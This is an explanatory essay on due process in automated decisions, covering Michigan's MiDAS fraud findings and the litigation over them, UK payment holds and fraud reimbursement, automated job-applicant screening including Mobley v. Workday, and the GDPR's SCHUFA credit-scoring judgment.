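The US Constitution forbids states to deprive anyone of property "without due process of law", and courts count unemployment benefits, wages and tax refunds as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. Recipients must learn the reasons in time to respond, and be able to present their case in person and confront adverse witnesses. The Court was concerned that people who lose welfare by mistake may have nothing to live on while they wait for a decision.

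*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) limited this rule by allowing the government to stop a man's disability benefits before holding a full hearing. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so an interruption will usually do less harm, and the decision rests largely on medical reports that an official can assess on paper. The government still had to give its reasons and let the recipient reply in writing before it stopped the payments.

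Courts now decide how much process a person should get, and when, by weighing three factors from *Mathews*:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk of error under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

One can read the test as a rough comparison of costs:

*reduction in the chance of error × harm from an error > cost of the extra procedure*

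Courts do not calculate this, and some of the harm cannot be measured in money. The left-hand side shrinks if the hearing comes after the harm can no longer be undone.

### The test applied to MiDAS

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, applied the test in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). Taking the claimants' allegations as true, it found that the private interest was significant, that the risk of error was "profound", and that the state's interest in saving money and effort did not justify acting without adequate notice. The court assessed the process as a whole, but the balance of these factors differs from step to step.

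When the system flags a claim, the claimant has lost nothing yet, so the test probably doesn't require a hearing. But errors were easiest to prevent at this stage. The agency could have asked employers which weeks a person had worked before treating an average as evidence.

The questionnaire was the only chance to respond before the finding, so a clear statement of the accusation would have been very valuable. Providing one would have taken almost no effort because, as the district court pointed out in 2021, the agency only had to add a basic reason for its suspicion to a form letter.

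The case for human judgment is strongest at the fraud finding, because the finding created the debt and ended the claimant's eligibility, and MiDAS could not determine intent. Adding staff probably would not have cost very much. MiDAS made 40,195 automated findings over 22 months, or just under 90 per working day. At half an hour each, six or seven full-time employees could have handled them. Many cases would have needed longer, but Batchelder notes that most of the agency's recovery actions were for more than $10,000.

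Seizure harmed claimants immediately, but the state had little reason to hurry. Michigan was usually recovering old payments, and the debts accrued interest while it waited. It could have checked that a claimant had received at least one notice before taking her wages, especially when the post office had returned its letters.

### When the claimants lost their property

Notice and a hearing must generally come before the loss, so the lawsuits depended on when the loss occurred. The state argued that it took nothing until the 30 days had passed, and that claimants could first go to an administrative judge, then to an appeal board and the courts. It also argued that no law had clearly forbidden automated findings.

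The defendants also had evidence that some claimants had seen more than they remembered. Someone opened Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she admitted deleting the agency's emails and leaving its letters unread.

In 2021 the district court rejected the state's main argument, holding that the agency had already ended the claimants' eligibility, demanded repayment and imposed penalties by the time the notices went out. The court found the questionnaires and notices inadequate but left a jury to decide how they had affected each of four claimants. It dismissed a fifth claimant's case because he, Hyon Pak, had received and answered the older form, which included the accusation.

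In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit reversed the decision 2–1 as it applied to two agency officials. The lower court had by then refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and none of the four remaining claimants had lost current benefits. The majority therefore dated the loss to the seizures and the refusals of new benefits, which came months or years after the notices. It held that the officials had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law, because no earlier case had clearly condemned the notices. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. The majority called MiDAS hard to defend as policy and said that cutting off current benefits without any process would still be unlawful. Claims against two contractors remained pending.

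In Batchelder's view, the loss occurred when fraud was found, so only the questionnaire counted as prior notice. The majority's date works well for a claimant who has read her notices and has 30 days to object, but someone who never received them could first learn of the accusation from the seizure, after the ordinary deadline for a protest had passed.

Bauserman and others sued in the state courts. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the harm occurred when the state took the claimants' property. Their six months to sue started only then, so Bauserman's case could proceed. In 2022 the court held, by four votes to three, that people can claim damages from the state for violations of Michigan's own due process guarantee. It did not decide whether MiDAS had violated that guarantee, and the case settled for $20 million. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the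 settlement gives the claimants back more than the agency had falsely said they owed.

### Changes after 2015

The agency switched off automated fraud findings in August 2015, after staff reported that MiDAS was labeling matters such as late filing as fraud. The next month, the Department of Labor told the agency that before finding fraud, it had to investigate fully and give the accused a chance to rebut the allegations. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency announced a settlement, in an earlier federal lawsuit, that made its new practices binding. Michigan has also cut the time the agency has to make a fraud finding from six years to three.

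Michigan kept using MiDAS, and Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) describes claimants' difficulties with it during the pandemic. Michigan law now prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. That rule might not have protected Davison, because employees handled her case and treated her silence as proof of fraud.

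## Suspicious bank payments: holding the money or freezing the account

Michigan's agency had plenty of time to hear people before it took their money, but a bank that suspects fraud has much less. Most transfers between British bank accounts go over Faster Payments, which delivers money almost immediately. A customer may lose her savings if the bank lets a fraudulent payment through, but if it stops a genuine one, she may miss her rent, or a small firm may be unable to pay its staff.

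In unauthorised fraud, a criminal uses someone's card or account without permission. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. APP fraud is harder for a bank to stop because the customer passes every identity check and wants the payment to go through.

### From the banking app to the second account

Suppose a man sees an advert for an investment fund and enters a payment of £4,000 in his banking app. His bank compares the name he typed with the name on the receiving account, a check called Confirmation of Payee. It may also show him a warning, and its software scores the payment for risk. He confirms, and seconds later the money reaches the account of a "mule", someone who receives or moves stolen money, often for somebody else. The mule sends it to a second mule at another bank, who may then send it abroad or convert it into cryptocurrency.

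| Intervention | Timing | What it can still save | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or name check | Before the customer confirms | The whole payment | The customer trusts the criminal, or the name matches |
| Hold and a call to the customer | Before the money leaves | The whole payment | The customer may insist, and genuine payments arrive late |
| Freeze of the payer's account | Before the money leaves, or between payments | Everything still in the account | It also stops rent, wages and food shopping |
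| Recall, with a freeze at the receiving bank | After the money arrives | Whatever the mule has not moved on | Someone has to notice the fraud first |
| Reimbursement | After the loss | The victim's finances, up to a limit | The criminal keeps the money |

The point of effect is when the money arrives. The point of no return comes later and is harder to date, because the receiving bank can return the money only while it is still in the first mule's account. *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the banking industry's trade body UK Finance, describes a shared platform on which the victim's bank can alert the receiving bank in real time. Such an alert makes it much more likely that the receiving bank can freeze the money, but somebody first has to realise that there was a fraud, and victims of investment scams sometimes take years to do so.

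Many scams involve several payments, so a bank that misses the first can still prevent much of the loss. In 2025 the average romance scam involved 9.7 payments and the average investment scam almost four. Criminals often begin with small sums that look ordinary, which makes the larger payments that follow harder to detect.

Bank staff sometimes catch a second payment in person. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and came back to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. A member of staff called the police, who arrested two men waiting outside in a van. The call was part of a scheme that trains branch staff to recognise signs of fraud. In 2025, staff made 12,034 emergency calls under the scheme and prevented losses of £58.8 million, or nearly £4,900 per call. Staff rarely get this opportunity, because most customers pay by phone or computer.

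Warnings and name checks work best when a criminal diverts a payment meant for someone else, for example by sending a house buyer false account details for her solicitor. These scams fell from over half of APP losses in 2020 to 24% in 2025. The rest, £437 million, came from scams in which the victim pays the person he means to pay, but for goods, investments or relationships that do not exist. The man with the £4,000 will see a matching name if the criminals gave him the account's real name, and he has already decided to trust them. To stop him, someone probably has to ask what he has been told about the fund, which is not in the payment data.

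### The UK's power to delay a payment

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have had more time for that conversation. Payment rules normally require the money to reach the recipient's account by the end of the next business day, as RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 impact assessment* explains. Before the change, a bank could therefore pause an "instant" payment for a day or refuse it, but it could not lawfully take longer to decide.

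The new regulations let it wait under these conditions:

- **Trigger.** The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer led to the order. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day.
- **Purpose.** It may use the delay only to decide whether to make the payment, for instance by questioning the customer.
- **Length.** The delay must be no longer than necessary. FIN.'s *Government finalises payment delay regulations* (2024) gives the maximum as four business days from receipt of the order.
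- **Notice.** The bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and what it needs from her, unless that would be unlawful. It is also liable for interest and charges that the delay causes her.

If the man orders his payment on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds and until the end of Friday to decide. If he orders it on a Thursday, the deadline for deciding is the following Wednesday, six days after the order.

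EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* quotes the minister who announced the draft as saying that it would give banks and police time to "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent". The extra three days help most if the customer is hard to reach or needs to talk to his family, but they may not help if the criminal has told him what to say when the bank calls. The rule does not require a person to review the payment, so a bank could spend the four days waiting for a customer to answer an automated message.

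Other instant payment systems leave less room for review. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer instant payments that arrive within ten seconds, which is enough time for software to check a payment but too short for a person to do so.

### Who pays for a missed fraud

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which someone is tricked into sending money, on domestic transfers. The victim's bank usually has five business days to pay and recovers half the cost from the bank that received the money. It may deduct up to £100, need not pay more than £85,000 per claim, and can refuse customers who were not careful enough. It cannot make the deduction or refuse a claim for lack of care if the customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

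On a £4,000 fraud with the full deduction, the customer loses £100 and each bank loses £1,950. The mule's bank generally did not have to contribute before, so the rule gives it a new reason to watch for suspicious incoming payments. But the rule excludes international payments, card payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. It also generally excludes transfers between a customer's own accounts.

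Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives the latest industry figures, shown here beside UK Finance's totals for the previous year.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud: prevented | £1.68 billion | £810.5 million |
| Unauthorised fraud: lost | £703.4 million | £343.5 million |
| APP fraud: lost | £576.4 million | £316 million |
| APP fraud: returned to victims | £354.3 million (61%) | £205.7 million (65%) |

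The Payment Systems Regulator reports a higher reimbursement rate than UK Finance does, with victims getting back 88% of the money in the 18 months to March 2026 (PSR, 2026). That figure covers only claims that qualify under the rule, about 301,500 of the 438,300 made. UK Finance's figure includes international payments and larger businesses, so it is a better guide to how much of all APP losses victims recover. Firms settled 82% of claims within five business days, soon enough for many victims to make their next rent payment.

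Reimbursement can undo much of the victim's financial loss, but the criminal still has the money. Reimbursement might also have made customers careless, though the regulator sees no sign of that, and firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care.

Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that the UK was still the only country to mandate reimbursement for APP fraud. The European Union is moving towards a narrower requirement. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed a Payment Services Regulation that would make banks refund customers deceived by criminals posing as their bank. Banks would have a long transition period before they had to comply.

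### Whether reimbursement reduced fraud

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that APP fraud over Faster Payments was 21% lower in the year after the rule took effect than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Yet UK Finance reported that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025 and by another 22% in the first half of 2026.

Frontier Economics dated each scam by when it happened, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the case, so UK Finance's 2025 total includes investment scams from years earlier. This difference explains much of the conflict between the two sources for 2025 but probably less of it for 2026. The number of cases rose by 25% in the first half of 2026, and 69% of them were purchase scams, which victims tend to notice once the goods fail to arrive.

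The cause of the fall is also unclear. Fraud fell most at the firms that had the highest rates before, which Frontier Economics takes as a sign that the new incentives worked. But firms with unusually high rates in one year would tend to improve anyway. The power to delay payments took effect 23 days after the reimbursement rule, and Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* lists it as outside the study's scope. Holds may therefore explain some of the £73 million, but nobody has measured how much.

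Firms spent an extra £44 to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17 to £29 million. That benefit would be £18 million higher if scams that victims have not yet reported fell in the same way, and £39 million lower if the rule caused the whole rise in international scams. Applying both adjustments gives a range of −£4 million to £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the net benefit is probably positive because fraud would otherwise have grown. The regulator planned a formal consultation on changes for December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

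### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its software flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 0.1% of the genuine ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Genuine payments | about 1,000 | about 998,800 | 999,800 |

The chance that a flagged payment is a fraud is

*160 ÷ (160 + 1,000) ≈ 14%*

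About six in seven of the payments the bank stops are genuine. The software correctly clears 99.9% of genuine payments, but only one payment in 5,000 is a fraud, so false alerts outnumber correct ones. The real proportion of frauds is probably lower. Frontier Economics counted about 35,000 scam payments a month, and Faster Payments carries roughly five billion payments a year, which makes fewer than 100 frauds per million payments. At 100 per million, only about 7% of alerts would be correct. The bank could raise the threshold for an alert, but it would then miss more than 40 frauds.

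Checking the alerts is still worthwhile. Based on UK Finance's 2025 figures, the average fraudulent payment is about £1,110, so the expected loss on a flagged payment is roughly £150. If the customer's bank has to reimburse her, it bears about half of that, which is more than a fifteen-minute call costs. At fifteen minutes each, the 1,160 alerts would take one person 290 hours, or about 41 working days.

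The bank has an incentive to stop too many payments because it must pay half the loss when it misses a fraud, whereas wrongly delaying a payment takes some staff time and perhaps means paying the customer's late fee. The bank does not compensate the customer for the time she loses or for damage to a supplier's trust in her.

### A short hold compared with an open-ended freeze

The bank can treat those 1,160 alerts in two ways. The assumptions here are invented, apart from the average loss.

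Under the first policy, the bank holds each payment and calls the customer. Reviewers clear 950 of the genuine payments after one business day and the other 50 after four. They stop 120 of the 160 frauds, and the other 40 go through because the customer gives a convincing explanation. The delays to genuine payments total 1,150 business days, but each delay affects only one payment, and customers can use the rest of their money throughout.

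Under the second policy, the bank freezes each customer's account until it finishes an investigation, which takes ten days on average. This stops all 160 frauds, but 1,000 innocent customers lose access to their accounts for a total of 10,000 days. Wages may still arrive, but the customers cannot spend them.

The freeze stops 40 more frauds, worth about £44,000, or £44 for each innocent customer. It is worth the harm only if ten days without an account costs the average customer little more than £44. One missed rent payment could easily cost more. The freeze would save more money if many of the 40 frauds were early payments in long scams, though the bank could also stop some of the later payments with further holds.

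Holding a payment is better than freezing the account mainly because it limits the damage while the bank is still unsure whether the payment is fraudulent. Once a reviewer has good evidence of fraud, the bank can refuse the payment or freeze the account. An immediate freeze makes more sense if a criminal has taken over the account, because they could empty it with other payments while the bank reviews the first.

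Once the victim's payment has reached the receiving bank, it is too late to hold it, and freezing the account that received it may be the only option. But that account's holder may be innocent too, for example someone who sold a phone to a buyer who paid with stolen money. The bank can limit the harm by blocking only the disputed sum.

Singapore allows a much longer restriction, but leaves the decision to the police. Under its Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, officers can order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is about to pay a scammer, even if that person refuses to believe it is a scam. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times. The account holder can ask for money for living expenses, which removes some of the worst effects of a mistake. The longer restriction addresses a weakness of the British hold, which ends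 within four business days whether or not the customer has changed their mind, though the bank may then refuse the payment.

### What is known about wrongful freezes

There is far less evidence on wrongful freezes than on fraud. The regulator's dashboard covers claims, refunds and how many days firms take to settle claims, but not the genuine payments that banks hold or the accounts they freeze by mistake. Frontier Economics found limited evidence that stronger controls had caused material wider harm, but it lacked the robust data to estimate some costs, including payment delays and difficulty in getting banking services. HMRC's data on its Child Benefit scheme had a similar gap.

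Customers may also find a freeze hard to challenge. If a bank has reported suspected money laundering to the authorities, telling the customer about the report can be a criminal offence. She may then be unable to provide the invoice or contract that would clear her, because she does not know which payment caused the problem.

In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance for consultation that covers automated freezes. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives a freeze over possible fraud as an example of a decision that can be a "significant decision", which requires legal safeguards if no person is meaningfully involved. The same type of decision may be significant for some people and not for others. A frozen account may only annoy a customer who has a second account, but it may leave another customer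 unable to buy food.

Like the benefits office, a bank rarely knows which of these customers it is dealing with. The draft advises organisations to apply the safeguards to every such decision unless they are confident they can tell the two groups apart.

The draft also requires a person to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while they can still change it. If software freezes an account at once and an employee reviews the freeze three days later, the review is too late to count as involvement in the original decision. A bank that holds a payment and calls the customer before deciding whether to freeze her account can meet this requirement for the freeze. The hold may still be automatic, and even a one-day hold could be significant for someone whose house purchase completes that afternoon.

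## Job applications: candidates rejected before anyone reads them

A job applicant whom software ranked 700th out of 1,000 may get a short rejection email or no reply, and she cannot tell whether anyone opened her application. This makes her rejection harder to contest than a stopped bank payment, which the customer usually learns about and can call to dispute. A manager generally makes the final hiring choice, but only from a list that the software has already shortened.

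### From the advert to the offer

Recruiters call hiring a funnel because each stage leaves fewer candidates. In this invented example, a company wants to hire five people for the same job.

| Stage | What software may do | Who can still get the job afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Advert | Choose who sees it | The 1,000 people who apply |
| Scoring | Score applications and online tests, then rank or reject candidates | The 100 highest scorers |
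| Shortlist | Show a manager the 100, sorted by score | The 20 whom the manager invites |
| Interview and offer | Record and score answers | The five whom the company hires |

The software leaves 900 people off the list before the manager starts reading. For them, that is the point of effect. The point of no return usually comes weeks later, when the company has filled its five posts or the candidate has taken another job. Until then, the company could easily go back to any of the 900, but nobody has a reason to.

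Candidates can go unread even if the software rejects no one. If it only ranks the 1,000 applications, and the manager reads from the top until she has found 20 good candidates, everyone further down is left without an interview by default.

### What a perfect final choice cannot repair

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 applicants would do the job very well. The software passes 30 of them, along with 70 weaker candidates. The manager then makes no mistakes at all. She recognises all 30 and hires five of them. A strong candidate's chance of a job is

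*with no filter: 5 ÷ 50 = 10%*

*after passing the filter: 5 ÷ 30 ≈ 17%*

*after failing the filter: 0%*

The manager could not hire the other 20 strong candidates, however good her judgment, because the software had rejected them before she began. The company gets five excellent employees either way, so it can't tell from its results that the software discarded 40% of the best applicants. It would notice only if strong candidates were scarce, for example if there were five for the five posts and the software passed three.

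An early filter can hide discrimination in the same way. Suppose 25 of the 50 strong candidates are over 40, and the software passes 10 of them but 20 of the 25 younger ones. A manager who ignores age and picks at random from those 30 will, on average, give a third of the jobs to older people, although they made up half of the strong candidates. An audit of her decisions would find nothing wrong, because she hires one in six of the strong candidates on her list from each age group. If she favoured the older people on her list to compensate, she would treat the younger ones unfairly and do nothing for the 15 older candidates the software rejected.

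### What British employers told the regulator

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers voluntarily told the ICO how they used automation in recruitment. *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's March 2026 report, found that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions, often without realising it. The ICO did not audit or investigate the employers, and it did not report how many had this problem. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than the rest, so the findings are better evidence of how the problem arises than of how common it is.

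Most of the employers believed their software only supported decisions. A typical tool analyses a candidate's written application and skills tests and produces a "fit" score, using weights that the recruiter has set for qualities such as adaptability. The employers argued that a person made the decision because they told hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand who went to the next stage. But they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

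A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that labels each candidate red, amber or green. The manager using it can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice she concentrates on the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicks the button each time.

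In the same hiring round, reviewers can therefore use real judgment on high scorers while rubber-stamping the rejection of low scorers. This helps explain why employers misdescribe their own process. Everyone a company hired was rated green, so when it traces how it came to hire someone, it finds a person weighing the evidence at every stage.

A hiring manager who reads only green files can turn down a weak candidate the software overrated, but she will not find a strong one it underrated. The benefits officer had the opposite blind spot and could not find false negatives.

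An experiment could measure how much scores sway managers by giving them the same applications with different scores. The results would apply to candidates whose applications a manager opens. They could not show how many good candidates' applications go unread in a real company, because the participants would see every application.

Surveys give conflicting impressions of how common automated rejection is. The ICO cites a poll of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. But in a government survey quoted in the ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), only 1% of businesses, and 10% of large firms, reported any automated decision-making in 2024. The assessment suggests the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment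 findings undermine that explanation, since employers that misclassify their tools as decision support would answer "no" in such a survey.

### The British test of meaningful human involvement

Under article 22A of the UK's data protection law, which Parliament added in 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". As with account freezes, the ICO tests whether a person can influence the decision before it applies. That person needs the authority, discretion and competence to change it. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the draft guidance also requires the person to be suitably trained and to understand the system's limitations, and occasional spot checks are not enough.

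In the ICO's example of a process that passes, the software ranks candidates by their answers to interview questions. A recruiter then reviews each candidate's score and answers, looks at other evidence such as CVs, and decides on each person.

A process that fails the test can still be lawful. The 2025 reform replaced a general ban on significant automated decisions, which had some exceptions, with a duty to provide safeguards. An employer may let software reject the red candidates if it meets the law's other conditions and provides the safeguards in the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). It must give candidates information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An employer that wrongly believes its managers make the decisions has no reason to provide these safeguards, which leaves red candidates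 without a real review or the right to ask for one.

Some employers involve people heavily earlier, when hiring managers and psychologists help design and configure the scoring. The ICO does not count this work. It happens long before any decision about a real candidate, so it cannot directly change a particular person's result. Baum and Laux would call it anticipatory oversight. It can be very valuable, because someone who removes a bad criterion before launch may help more applicants than any later reviewer. But the designers cannot know that a particular applicant will have a two-year gap in her CV because she was caring for her father, so they cannot make an exception for her.

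Design work seems more adequate if the criterion is specific and leaves little to judge, such as a driving licence for a driving job. The ICO acknowledges that some employers use algorithms to apply fixed criteria of this kind. A fit score is different because nobody has decided in advance what it should be for a given person. (Whether such a score can count as the decision even if a person acts on it later is the issue in the EU's SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring.)

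The guidance still appears to be a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and a new body, the Information Commission, took over its functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In November the regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The wording about meaningful involvement is already in the law, so employers can know the basic rule before the guidance is final. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reported that 16 companies had acted on the ICO's recommendations by the end of March.

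### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns who is responsible for the early stages when an employer buys its screening software from another company. Workday supplies personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform from 2017 onwards and was rejected every time. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

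Workday argued that anti-discrimination law does not cover software vendors. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The federal laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated a traditional part of hiring to its software, namely rejecting or advancing candidates. She saw no legal difference between delegating this task to a program and to a person.

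Lin supported her reading with a hypothetical case in which a vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. If the vendor were not liable either, apparently nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

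Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends the agency theory against the objection that employers do not control the software. An agent normally acts under someone's control, and employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang replies that the law requires only a right of control, which employers keep because they can switch off features, audit the results, override a decision or end the contract. This is a reasonable reading of agency law, but a right of control does not ensure protection in practice, because an employer can override only the rejections it knows about.

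In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim. Workday had argued that its software does not recommend candidates or screen them out. Its Candidate Skills Match tool compares an application with the job posting and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin held in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that software can participate in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically. The alleged harm was that older applicants had to compete "on unequal footing". On this theory, a final human decision does not defeat the claim, because the disadvantage arose earlier.

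Lin has since ruled on two other attempts to narrow the case. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants can bring this kind of age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

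More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates or whether Workday was in fact an agent.

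Workday says there is no evidence that its software scored most of the people who joined. That may be true, since customers can leave the features off. But an applicant cannot tell from a rejection email whether a feature was on, so people who were scored would usually have no evidence of it.

Workday also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But most applications for any job end in rejection or silence, so both groups would show these outcomes even if the software had greatly reduced older people's chances. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at each group of employers, but according to Workday, the data that the plaintiffs obtained do not include ages.

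### The employers' case for filtering

Employers have good reasons to use a filter. Reading 1,000 applications at five minutes each takes 83 hours, or about 12 working days. Without software, a manager who has time for only 100 might read the first 100 to arrive. If arrival order is unrelated to ability, these would include about five of the 50 strong candidates, compared with the 30 that the imperfect software in the example passes.

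Human screening is also uneven. A recruiter may read later applications less carefully than earlier ones, two recruiters may disagree about the same CV, and either may favour people who resemble them. Software can apply one standard to everyone. The ICO accepts that automated tools let employers handle large volumes quickly and consistently, and its research found that people were generally comfortable with software filtering CVs. They were warier of tools that profile candidates, such as online behavioural assessments.

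Consistency has a drawback if many employers use the same tool. Suppose a strong candidate applies to ten companies, and each has a 40% chance of wrongly screening her out. If ten recruiters make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject her at this stage is

*0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001, or about 1 in 10,000*

If all ten companies use one program that makes the same mistake about her each time, the chance is 40%. Real tools fall somewhere in between, because they compare the candidate with different job postings and employers can configure them differently. Workday stresses those differences in its defence. Mobley's hundred rejections could have come from a shared error or from ordinary bad luck in a crowded market, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

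### Reading a sample of the rejected applications

The company in the example could read a random 90 of the 900 rejected applications in seven and a half hours. On average, it would find two of the 20 strong candidates and miss the other 18, and there is about a 12% chance that it would find none. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find individual candidates who should not have been rejected.

Sampling is more useful for checking the filter, provided the company repeats it. If one sample of 90 applications contains two strong candidates, all 900 could plausibly contain anywhere from about two to 70. If ten similar hiring rounds produce 20 strong candidates in 900 sampled applications, the plausible range narrows to roughly 12 to 31 per round. The company can then judge whether the filter rejects too many strong candidates and adjust it for future applicants.

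The sample has to be random for this estimate to work. Reading only the applications just below the cut-off would probably find more strong candidates per hour, but it would miss anyone the software badly misjudged, such as an engineer whose foreign degree it did not recognise. The company should also hide the scores and mix in some applications that passed, because a reader who knows that every application was rejected will tend to agree with the software.

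A company can also compare how often different groups pass the scoring stage. The ICO expects employers to monitor for bias, including through monthly reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. In the earlier example, checking who reached the manager's list could have revealed the disadvantage for older candidates, which a review of her choices would have missed. Like sampling, this comparison mainly helps later applicants.

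### Offering a real review on request

Unlike a random sample, a review on request fits the British safeguards, and it helps the person who asks. If 5% of the 900 ask and each review takes ten minutes, the 45 reviews take seven and a half hours, the same as the sample. If strong candidates are no more likely to ask than others, the 45 will include only one of the 20. Strong candidates should make up a larger share of those who ask if the company tells people which qualifications the software found missing, because anyone who has them will know there is a mistake to correct.

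The reviewer needs to read the application afresh and have the authority to reinstate the candidate, and a job must still be open. If the company sends its rejections only after it has filled the five posts, a candidate whose review succeeds can get only an apology and an invitation to apply again. The company could instead tell candidates as soon as the software has made its list, allow a week for review requests, and keep two of the 20 interview places free until it has read those requests.

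## Credit scores and tax returns: which step the law counts as the decision

When a bank refuses a loan, it often relies on a score that a credit agency calculated and sold to it. Both companies can then deny having made an automated decision, the agency because it refused nobody and the bank because one of its employees made the refusal. The applicant's legal rights depend on which step counts as the decision.

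### Article 22 and the "preparatory" step

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions about people based solely on automated processing, if they have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. It allows such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

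The regulation does not define "decision", so a firm can call every automated step preparatory and say that an employee makes the decision at the end. A benefits office, for example, could say that its software only matches, scores and lists claimants, and that the decision comes when an officer clicks "suspend". On that reading, Article 22 would never apply to the automated steps that settled most of the outcomes.

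### The SCHUFA judgment

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her score as 85.96% and described its method in broad terms. It would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, and it said its customers made the actual decisions.

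OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint, and then went to court. The German judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), whether calculating a score could already be an automated decision. The court held that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It went through three conditions:

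1. **There is a decision.** The court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
2. **It is solely automated.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.
3. **It has a significant effect.** The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases".

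The court also wanted to close a gap in protection that arises when two companies split the process. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank might have to, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, so the applicant could be left without an explanation.

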